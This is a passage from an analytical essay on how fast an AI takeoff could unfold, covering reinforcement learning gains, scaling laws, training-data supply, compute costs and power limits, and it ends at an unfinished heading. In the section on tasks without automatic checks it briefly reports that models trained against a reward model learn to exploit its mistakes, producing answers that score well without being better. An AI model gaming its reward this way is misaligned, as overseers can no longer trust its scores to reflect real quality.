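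Later work has mostly studied this ability to combine skills, and the results conflict. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a small model trained on pairs of problems joined together scored 69 percent on chains of three, compared with 40 percent when trained on the original problems. Park, Kaur and Arora found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) that models trained on number puzzles could solve larger ones, including some whose solutions had a structure absent from training. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended chains from two parts to between three and five only if the model had already seen some two-part examples. Without them it brought no improvement, even though the model had every separate skill. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that practice on separate skills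 may not be enough, while practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. What a model learns to combine seems to depend heavily on the tasks people set it.

Later work has also supported the more sceptical view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the gain from short training came from putting answers in the right format. A further 2,000 steps produced a modest but real improvement, from 30 to 41 percent. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) had also found large gains from prolonged training, of 55 percent on logic puzzles and 15 percent in mathematics. Yue and colleagues saw base models overtake trained ones as the number of attempts grew, but this does not always happen, at least in the first few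 dozen attempts. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), Yin, Fu and colleagues found trained models ahead of their base model on competition mathematics at every number of attempts up to 32, the most they tried.

The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable old one matters less for long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning produces solutions the base model lacked by making each step more reliable. If a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each right 90 percent of the time, it completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail a test that allowed 128 attempts. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds nine times in ten. In practice, the model has gained the ability to prove the theorem, even though the base model could already do each step.

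The pass-at-k dispute is therefore a poor guide to how far reinforcement learning can go. Reliability alone could make a model much better than people at long problems whose steps are all familiar, but it would not help the model find a step that nobody had thought of. The controlled experiments on finding new steps are discouraging, but they mostly use small models and short training, and a negative result from a model with 4 billion parameters is weak evidence about a frontier model. The largest recent model among these experiments kept improving. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 1,700 coding tasks, and its scores rose by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on six outside tests. On the hardest test, which involves building software over several hours, it went from completing 1 of 20 tasks to completing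 5.

### Tasks without an automatic check

All those coding tests have automatic checks. A good deal of the intellectual work that matters for a takeoff has none.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that had received extra training in reasoning. They found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other fields. Because the models differed in many ways, the researchers also trained two copies of one base model using only mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. Both improved greatly at mathematics. On four tests of skills such as conversation and following instructions, the base model's average score was 46 percent, which fell to 21 percent after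 imitation training and rose to 53 percent after reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics need not make a model narrower. It is weaker evidence about tasks that nobody can check, because a computer can score these four tests too.

Yin and colleagues came closer to the question by training copies of one small model on the same number of prompts while varying the source of the prompts and the reward. Some copies received mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. Others received everyday requests, with rewards from a *reward model*, a separate model trained on human preferences to score answers. The researchers measured conversational ability by how often a language model judge preferred a copy's answers to a reference model's.

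| Training | Mathematics test (MATH500) | Conversation test (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics problems, automatic check | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Everyday requests, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics improved conversation a lot, but only about half as much as training on conversation itself. More checkable data did not close the gap. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many questions, from many fields, scored 30.3 on the conversation test. Training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, which is surprising because the reward model was never given any correct answers.

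DeepSeek's results at successive stages of training support the same conclusion. One round of reinforcement learning, aimed at reasoning, raised the AIME score by 15 points and the score on the same conversation test by about 6. The final round, which added rewards based on human preferences, raised the AIME score by about 2 points and the conversation score by about 25.

A reward model can therefore partly replace an automatic check, but it makes training depend on people again. It learned what people prefer, and people may be unable to tell an excellent legal strategy from one that merely sounds excellent. Models trained against it also learn to exploit its mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that longer training against a reward model can produce answers that score well without being better, so DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. Human demonstrations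 don't solve the problem either, because, as Chan and colleagues note, people may struggle to produce useful ones for a system more capable than they are.

The conversation tests share this weakness. A score of 61 means that a judge often preferred the model's answers, but no such score could show that the model gives better advice than the best human adviser. Showing that would require someone to follow the advice and see how it turned out, which is slow and expensive for the same reasons that make the task hard to train on. Slow transfer to such work would delay a takeoff in the full sense, but it may delay the automation of AI research less, since AI agents can quickly test a change to a training method and measure whether it helped. Much of the research that would drive an intelligence explosion is therefore closer to Go than to legal advice, although this isn't true of deciding which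 questions deserve months of work.

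## Scaling laws and the supply of training data

Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from whatever the model learned in pretraining, so the speed of a takeoff depends partly on how much models can still gain from more pretraining. Researchers estimate this by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and measuring how well each predicts unseen text. They fit a formula, called a *scaling law*, to the results and use it to predict how well a larger training run would do.

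The usual measure of prediction is the *loss*, and a lower loss means better prediction. At each point in the test text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text.

### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. They fitted this formula to the results:

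L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training text. The constants A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as the model and the text grow. The paper's values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

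The law is named after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. Making both the model and the text ten times larger would take about 100 times as much compute, because training compute is roughly proportional to N times D. The size term would fall to 0.038 and the data term to 0.086, and the predicted loss would be about 1.81.

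A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically assigns the right token a probability of about 14 percent, and a loss of 1.81 raises that to about 16 percent. Because this difference multiplies across tokens, the larger model would assign a typical 100-token passage about 200,000 times the probability that the smaller one does. Returns still diminish, and another hundredfold increase in compute would lower the loss by only 0.06, half as much as the first.

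The published constants in the Chinchilla formula were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early, which one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed, and that rounding the exponents for print had made the fit worse. Their values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

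| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times more of both | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Loss of a perfect predictor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |

With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's loss was 0.16 above the floor rather than 0.25, so there was less to gain from more text of the same kind.

Either version describes diminishing returns more reliably than it forecasts a particular run. The largest model in the fit had 16 billion parameters, while the larger run in the example has 700 billion. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts large runs poorly from small ones, with errors that grow as the gap in compute widens.

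### From loss to ability

A model's loss is a poor guide to what it can do. Chinchilla used about as much training compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters, trained on about a fifth as much text. Their losses should differ by less than 0.06 under the original formula. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

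The loss gives easy tokens the same weight as important ones. Suppose one token in every thousand depends on a hard piece of reasoning, and a new model raises the probability of getting it right from 1 percent to 50 percent. That could turn a useless research assistant into a good one, but it lowers the average loss by only 0.004. Better guesses about names and phrasing could by themselves lower the loss by thirty times as much.

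As models get larger, their loss can fall smoothly while their ability at a task rises abruptly, improves steadily or declines. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists two patterns that researchers have studied in relation to scaling: *emergent abilities*, which seem absent in smaller models and then appear in larger ones, and *inverse scaling*, in which larger models do worse at a task.

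The scaling formula is also compatible with the break that Cotton-Barratt predicted. The formula stays the same near expert level, so the loss could keep falling at the predicted rate there while users noticed little improvement.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers have also increasingly used compute for reinforcement learning and for letting trained models reason for longer. Neither use has a scaling law as well tested as Chinchilla's.

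Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) looking for one. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the *pass rate*, the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training. An S-shaped curve fitted the results well. With the symbols changed slightly, it is:

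R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (H/C)^s)

R is the pass rate after training with compute C, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and M is the maximum that the curve approaches. H is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. If s is 2, the model has made 90 percent of its gain when C is three times H, and 99 percent when C is ten times H.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000. Any such curve must level off, because no model can score above 100 percent on a test, so the informative results are how high the maximum is and what changes it. For an earlier version of their method, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the fitted maximum from 52 to 61 percent. Longer answers and larger batches of problems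 also raised it, though they slowed progress at first. A larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's best results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The maximum therefore depends on the model, the training method and the set of problems, and a developer who reaches it can change any of these.

Scores must eventually level off on any test with a maximum score, but developers can't easily tell during a training run how near that plateau is. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line to two runs. On the straight line, each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Over the first 200 training steps, both fitted almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable. When the researchers extended the runs to 350 steps, which took nearly twice the compute, the model trained only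 on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, but the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. When Meta introduced its model Muse Spark in 2026, it reported the straight-line pattern on the problems used in training, a pattern that could appear whether a plateau was near or far away.

Models also perform better when they reason for longer after training. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord compared the gains from this with those from reinforcement learning, using charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. On the AIME mathematics competition, increasing inference compute about 100-fold raised the score from 20 to 80 percent. Achieving the same gain through reinforcement learning seemed to require increasing training compute about 10,000-fold. In general, a given gain took about twice as many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of reinforcement-learning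 compute as of inference compute.

One likely reason is that reinforcement learning provides very little information per token. In pretraining, the model gets a correction for every token. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then receive a single mark, right or wrong.

Ord argued that reinforcement learning had improved models for little extra compute only because developers had started with so little of it. If it uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total compute for training by about 9 percent. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total 5.5-fold. Further gains would then have to come mostly from more inference compute, which developers need every time they use the model. This matters for a takeoff because if an AI needs 30 times as much reasoning to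 do expert work, the same chips can run only a thirtieth as many copies.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees with Ord that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve by reasoning longer. But it argues that the evidence on reinforcement learning is limited and that the methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. The cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls quickly, so high inference costs may not last. I think these objections weaken Ord's measurements, which describe two early models from one company.

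### When public text runs out

A bigger pretraining run needs more text as well as more chips. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase model size and the amount of text in equal proportion, so 100 times the compute calls for about ten times the text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimated how long the supply of text would last.

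Epoch AI based its estimate on the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. At roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, the index holds over 400 trillion tokens. The full calculation gives 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Developers can probably use only 10 to 40 percent of this without lowering quality, but training on the good part more than once makes up for much of the loss. *Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI's summary of the revised work, puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

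In 2024 the largest training sets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and they had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a set of 10 trillion tokens would grow to about 330 trillion by 2028. Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate is that a single training run would use the whole stock in 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. The estimate moves about a year earlier if developers train smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

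Demand for data may have grown more slowly than this. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, reports that companies held back from larger pretraining runs because training models to reason gave comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Such a pause delays the date when the data runs out but does not increase the supply.

A training run that used all the text would take around 5 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, about 1,000 times the estimate for GPT-4, and the cost might stop developers before they got that far. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, the predicted loss for such a run is only about 0.02 above the floor. This is a long extrapolation, and the uncertainty about the floor itself is larger than 0.02. Still, it suggests that when ordinary web text runs out, models may have little left to gain from it in average loss. Rare,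 difficult tokens could be an exception.

### Repeated, rewritten and synthetic text

The easiest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text again. As Villalobos and colleagues summarise it, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that repetition could make up for losing as much as three quarters of the text. The model learns less from later passes because it has already learned most of what the text contains. The experiments indicated that repetition could be as useful as having, at most, 3 to 15 times the original text. Reaching the top of that range would take an excessive number of passes, so Villalobos and colleagues assumed a limit of 5 times.

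Adding social media and private messages might increase the raw stock of human text about sixfold, to 3 quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half because demand grows so fast. It would also seriously breach people's privacy. Paying people to write is impractical at this scale. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

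Models can produce text much more cheaply than people can. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The simplest way to use models for training data is to have them rewrite existing text. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chipmaker Nvidia had a model rephrase web pages of fairly good quality using five prompts, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. Nvidia also translated pages into English. After training had begun, its developers noticed that their automatic quality checks had given high scores to translated advertisements and small talk, and they later removed about 10.6 percent of the translated material. Rewriting gives a model more ways to learn what a page contains, but the knowledge still comes from the page's author.

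*Synthetic data* in the fuller sense contains solutions or ideas that the model itself worked out. When models train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output, their text can become more uniform and less realistic with each round. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Keeping only output that passes a check works better still, so synthetic data works best for tasks whose answers can be checked.

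The other substitute for text is a *training environment*, an artificial setting in which a model acts and earns rewards, such as a copy of an office program with a list of tasks to finish. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers. They spend far more on compute, though perhaps a fifth of that, by some guesses, also goes into generating data.

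### Which plateaus are likely

These experiments make it likely that gains from pretraining will level off if developers add parameters and chips without adding text. With 1.4 trillion tokens and the original Chinchilla constants, the loss of even an infinitely large model would not fall below about 1.85. Gains from reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems will probably level off as well. In both cases one input has stopped growing, and the plateau is not tied to human ability in particular. It could be below expert level in one field and far above it in another.

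It is much less clear whether progress as a whole would flatten, because each experiment measures the effect of adding compute to one method, and developers keep changing their methods. Meta, for example, reports that Muse Spark needed less than a tenth of the compute of an earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, to reach the same ability. If such improvements continue, the curve for each method can level off while the best available model keeps improving. The experiments also mostly cover prediction, mathematics and code, so they provide hardly any evidence about fields where answers are hard to check.

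How long a takeoff lasts therefore depends on whether AI could find new methods, and new data for them, faster than the old ones stopped producing improvements.

### Whether data would slow self-improving AI

*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents the case that AI could not pass quickly from near-human to superhuman ability, or at least not in months. The main sceptics in the article are Tom Reed, a former researcher at the institute GovAI, and Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) answers similar objections.

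The simplest objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI has improved by using exponentially more data, which can't continue. Forethought replies that an explosion doesn't require this growth, because better software achieves the same ability with less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. This answer is good but incomplete. Forethought accepts that some software improvements may pay off only in larger runs with more data, and that this could very plausibly prevent an explosion. It counts this as a shortage of compute, but that classification doesn't affect how long a takeoff would last.

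A stronger objection is that AI needs far more examples than people do. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have needed vastly more practice. If AI had to see millions of examples of every job, collecting them would take years. Forethought expects automated researchers to invent a learning method at least as efficient as a person's, which could let AI learn from the same messy experience that people do. Forethought also points out that learning methods transfer well between tasks, and that the common objection that a model good at one thing is bad at another is about trained models. The same method trained AI to master both chess and Go, and a network design that researchers developed for text also works for images and sound.

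Human learning proves that such a method is possible, but not that AI would find it within months. Reed thinks an otherwise excellent automated researcher would be worst at inventing whole new approaches. Forethought admits it is unclear how much more efficiently language models now learn from data than they used to. Without knowing that trend, nobody can extrapolate to a date. This seems to me the weakest part of the case for a fast takeoff.

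Training data also has to get better as AI does. At present, companies can pay bankers or programmers to demonstrate their work, or build an environment around software that people have already written. Once AI is better than the experts, it can no longer improve by copying them. McIntyre says that expertise already limits how quickly his company can build good environments, and that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop." Forethought agrees that progress would slow at this point, but argues that it would still accelerate afterwards, because the lack of experts to copy would hinder every later step about equally.

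Suppose successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50 percent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates. But if the multiplier on each time doubled with every step, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, each improvement would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. A growing delay is plausible if more advanced work takes longer to check. However, Forethought notes that data in many areas is already close to the best that experts can produce. If progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

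Forethought raises another difficulty that sceptics might have missed. Today's models understand current AI techniques partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. When AI invents a new technique, no such material exists, so the AI could be worse at using its own inventions than at using ours. It could write the material itself, but that would take time and compute. Forethought expects all these problems together to at most double the time a software intelligence explosion takes.

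The two sides are closer on what happens before AI reaches expert level. Reed argues that AI research involves many skills that people learn only from experience, such as judging which experiments are worth running, and that much of this knowledge has never been written down. Forethought concedes that a lack of such data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. This delay would postpone a takeoff but not necessarily slow it, since AI could still move quickly past expert level once it got there.

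Forethought and Reed disagree most about how quickly AI that is superhuman at AI research would learn the work done in the rest of the economy, which it must do to complete a takeoff. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in every job. It expects AI to learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion. Reed replies that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, developers would need months of recordings before they could begin, the first attempt would fail, and such delays would add up to several years.

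Reed's objection is strongest for work whose results take a long time to appear. No number of cameras can record in four months how a decision turns out after ten years, although people have to learn such work from limited experience too. For most office work, Forethought's timetable is believable if the efficient learning method exists and companies agree to share their data. Developers could test the first condition before any explosion by measuring how many examples a method developed on mathematics and programming needs to master an unfamiliar accounting system or a government database.

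## The cost and physical limits of larger training runs

A larger training run needs more chips, electricity and money as well as more data. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. The cost of a run has grown about 3.5-fold a year, while the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, so on a logarithmic scale higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in compute and better chips for the rest.

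### The price of one run

The largest training run of publicly known size produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, by Epoch AI's estimate. Companies seldom publish what a run cost, but other figures allow a rough calculation. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the start of that year and 1.7 million at the end. If it had the equivalent of a million on average, each cost around $16,000 for the year.

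Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days, using 4 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). At the same efficiency, training Grok 4 would have taken about 40,000 chip-years, worth roughly $600 million.

Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. It could already complete a three-month training run of about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, ten times as many as Grok 4 took, at a cost of about $6 billion.

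These figures leave out researchers' pay and the experiments that come before a run. The experiments are a large omission, because Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and inference each use about a third of AI's electricity.

### How long a thousandfold increase takes

If training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a thousandfold increase takes ln 1000 / ln *g* years. For comparison, compute grew about 10,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

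| Assumption | Growth factor per year | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| The trend since 2020 continues | 5 | 4.3 |
| The trend continues, but runs stop getting longer | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Spending grows 70 percent a year | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| Spending grows 23 percent a year | 1.8 | 11.4 |
| Spending stops growing and only chips improve | 1.49 | 17.3 |

Infrastructure spending at five large technology companies has recently grown at a rate of 70 percent, while the cash their operations generate has grown at 23 percent, according to Epoch AI figures reported by The Decoder. Under the first assumption, spending on a single run would have to rise more than 200-fold, from $600 million to about $130 billion. Even then, compute would only slightly more than double in six months.

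A developer could roughly triple its training compute at once by stopping all experiments and no longer serving customers. It could also try to rent or buy chips from others. But OpenAI already used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so even taking over all of it would have given the company only seven to ten times as much. Together, the two steps would increase training compute by a factor of 20 or 30, and a developer could take them only once. Yudkowsky's 2008 picture of an AI that suddenly spreads onto 5,000 times as much hardware no longer fits a leading developer.

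### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

In *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, Emberson and Edelman (2025) of Epoch AI found that longer runs had contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. The length of frontier runs had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

The limit comes from a trade-off that Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* describes. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start now, or wait for better chips and methods and train for a shorter time. Suppose that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*. A run that lasts *L* years before the deadline then does useful work in proportion to

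L × e^(−gL)

This is greatest when L = 1/g. Emberson and Edelman put the yearly improvement at 1.35-fold for chips and 3-fold for training methods, so *g* is ln 1.35 + ln 3, or 1.40. The best length is therefore 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, and their range is 6 to 14 months. At the recent rate of growth, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, possibly as early as August 2025 or as late as September 2029. After that, developers who want to keep up the earlier pace of growth have to add chips faster.

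By the same formula, faster progress during a takeoff would make shorter training runs worthwhile. If training methods improved ten times as fast as they do now, the best length would fall to about a month. Chan and colleagues list long training runs among the possible limits on an intelligence explosion, but the usual length of three months or more is a choice that suits today's rate of progress. However, a one-month run performs only about an eighth as much computation as an 8.6-month run on the same chips, so better methods would have to make up that difference before they produced any net gain.

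### Electricity, chips and construction

In 2024 Epoch AI asked how large a training run would be technically feasible by 2030, and estimated a range for each constraint.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Supply of chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
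| Unavoidable delays in the calculation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Training runs face delays because a network's layers have to run in order, and each training step has to wait for the one before. Adding chips allows more text to be processed in each step, but beyond a certain point this helps little.

The study concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be possible, and that electricity would run short first, followed by chips. Such a run would use 5,000 times as many operations as Llama 3.1 405B's, which needed 27 megawatts. The study expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of four, less precise arithmetic to halve it, and a longer run to spread the work over three times as many days. The run would then need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts. For comparison, all US data centres together drew about 20 gigawatts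 on average in 2024.

So far the build-out has kept up with this projection. The study projected about 30 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity in the United States by 2030, up from 3 gigawatts in North America at the end of 2023. By July 2026, AI compute was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Hyperion, the largest planned site on its list, should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, the record would double more slowly, about every 11 months, although companies may still announce a larger site.

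At that slower pace, a site with the equivalent of 10 million H100s would open around the middle of 2029. It could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations in nine months using the less precise arithmetic, so the 2024 projection still looks achievable. But a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so if a takeoff began next year and lasted a few months, almost every site that could contribute to it would already be under construction.

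Chip supply is growing more slowly than training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Frontier developers can increase their compute faster than chip supply grows only by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

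If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would have 40 percent after about two and a half years and over 80 percent after five. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* concludes that they could not then keep quadrupling their compute unless the whole industry more than doubled its capital spending every year. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, three doublings would take it to $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 8 percent of the world's output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

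Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy has a similar slowdown. Without help from AI in research, effective compute in the largest training run grows about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold a year once developers can no longer devote a larger fraction of the world's chips to it.

That slower growth is still fast. Even if the industry stopped increasing its spending, it would keep adding chips for years, and the new chips would be better than the old ones.

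### Who pays

The 2024 study did not address whether companies would be willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, but by late 2026 they were. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year before, and expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

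It is unclear how long the companies can keep this up. Epoch AI projected in June that infrastructure spending at those four companies and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations around the third quarter, and it did. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that in their most recent quarter the five spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operations. The others have reserves and can borrow or sell shares, as Alphabet, Google's parent company, did when it raised $85 billion. But 52 percent of fund managers in a Bank of America survey in November expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

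Alphabet expects to spend markedly more in 2027, while Oracle expects its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Microsoft lowered its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering data centre capacity. Still, funding looks more fragile than physical supply, because investors can change their minds in a quarter, whereas engineers can plan around a shortage of electricity three to five years ahead.

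### An argument for a takeoff that lasts decades

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, bases a much longer timetable on these limits in *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.

Nesov expects that some time between 2028 and 2032 AI will be able to learn almost any subject without human help. When a model is weak at something, AI will write practice tasks and ways of grading them, then train the next model on those tasks. The AI will reason 100 to 1,000 times as fast as a person, but it will acquire deep new skills only through building the next model, which takes weeks to months each time. Most of that time is spent waiting for training to finish on the chips, so replacing the human engineers saves little of it. Smaller models would train faster but would probably not be capable enough to run the process.

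More chips would shorten each round, but Nesov thinks their supply will start growing more slowly at about the same time. Transistors hardly shrink any more. New chip designs also require more work from the lithography machines that print them, and the supply of those machines is limited. After 2028, the amount of new compute added each year would rise slowly, and around 2032, old chips being retired would begin to offset the new compute.

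The remaining way to get far more compute is for AI to build it. In Nesov's timetable, AI makes general-purpose robots useful by 2030 to 2034, and industry takes three to five years to switch to making them. By 2034 to 2039, an automated robot industry can support as much chip production as the human one. If the robot industry then doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years, and between 2044 and 2050 AI can train new models a thousand times as fast as at the start. Any breakthrough that slow-learning AI had failed to make would then arrive within months.

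This long timetable is an upper bound on how long a takeoff could take, and it applies if nobody finds a missing breakthrough, such as a method for learning continuously from experience. Nesov says one could come at any time and forecasts a much earlier takeoff, with a 50 percent chance by 2032.

Readers of the essay doubted both parts of that scenario. One objected that two decades without a substantial new idea would be the longest gap between major technical advances since the invention of flight. Nesov answered that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, took more than 60 years to invent. The reader replied that it would have been useless on earlier computers. That is a good reply, but it also supports Nesov's position, since it suggests that new methods tend to follow new hardware.

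Other objections concern the supply of chips. Manufacturers can see the shortage coming and expand, Google and Chinese companies are building alternatives to Nvidia's products, and investors may pay for robot factories well before robots are profitable, as they did for data centres. These points could move Nesov's dates by several years, but they don't remove the gap between how fast AI thinks and how fast people can build chip factories.

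The weakest step is the claim that slow-learning AI would have no significant advantage over people in finding the missing breakthrough, since fast reasoning by a very large number of copies looks like an advantage. Better training methods would also shorten each round of learning without any new chips. Nesov replies that over 90 percent of past improvement in methods came from growing compute, and that such improvement would stop when compute stopped growing.

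Much depends on that figure. If methods keep improving threefold a year on fixed hardware, effective compute grows a thousandfold in about six years, even without help from AI. If nine tenths of the improvement disappears, the same gain takes about 63 years. Chan and colleagues accept that some improvements depend on scale, such as the transformer, which brings large gains in large training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. They also note that compute and methods improved together historically, which makes it hard to tell how much progress each caused. Until someone separates their effects, Nesov's slow scenario is possible, but there is no particular reason to treat it as the most likely outcome.

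### How many researchers existing chips could run

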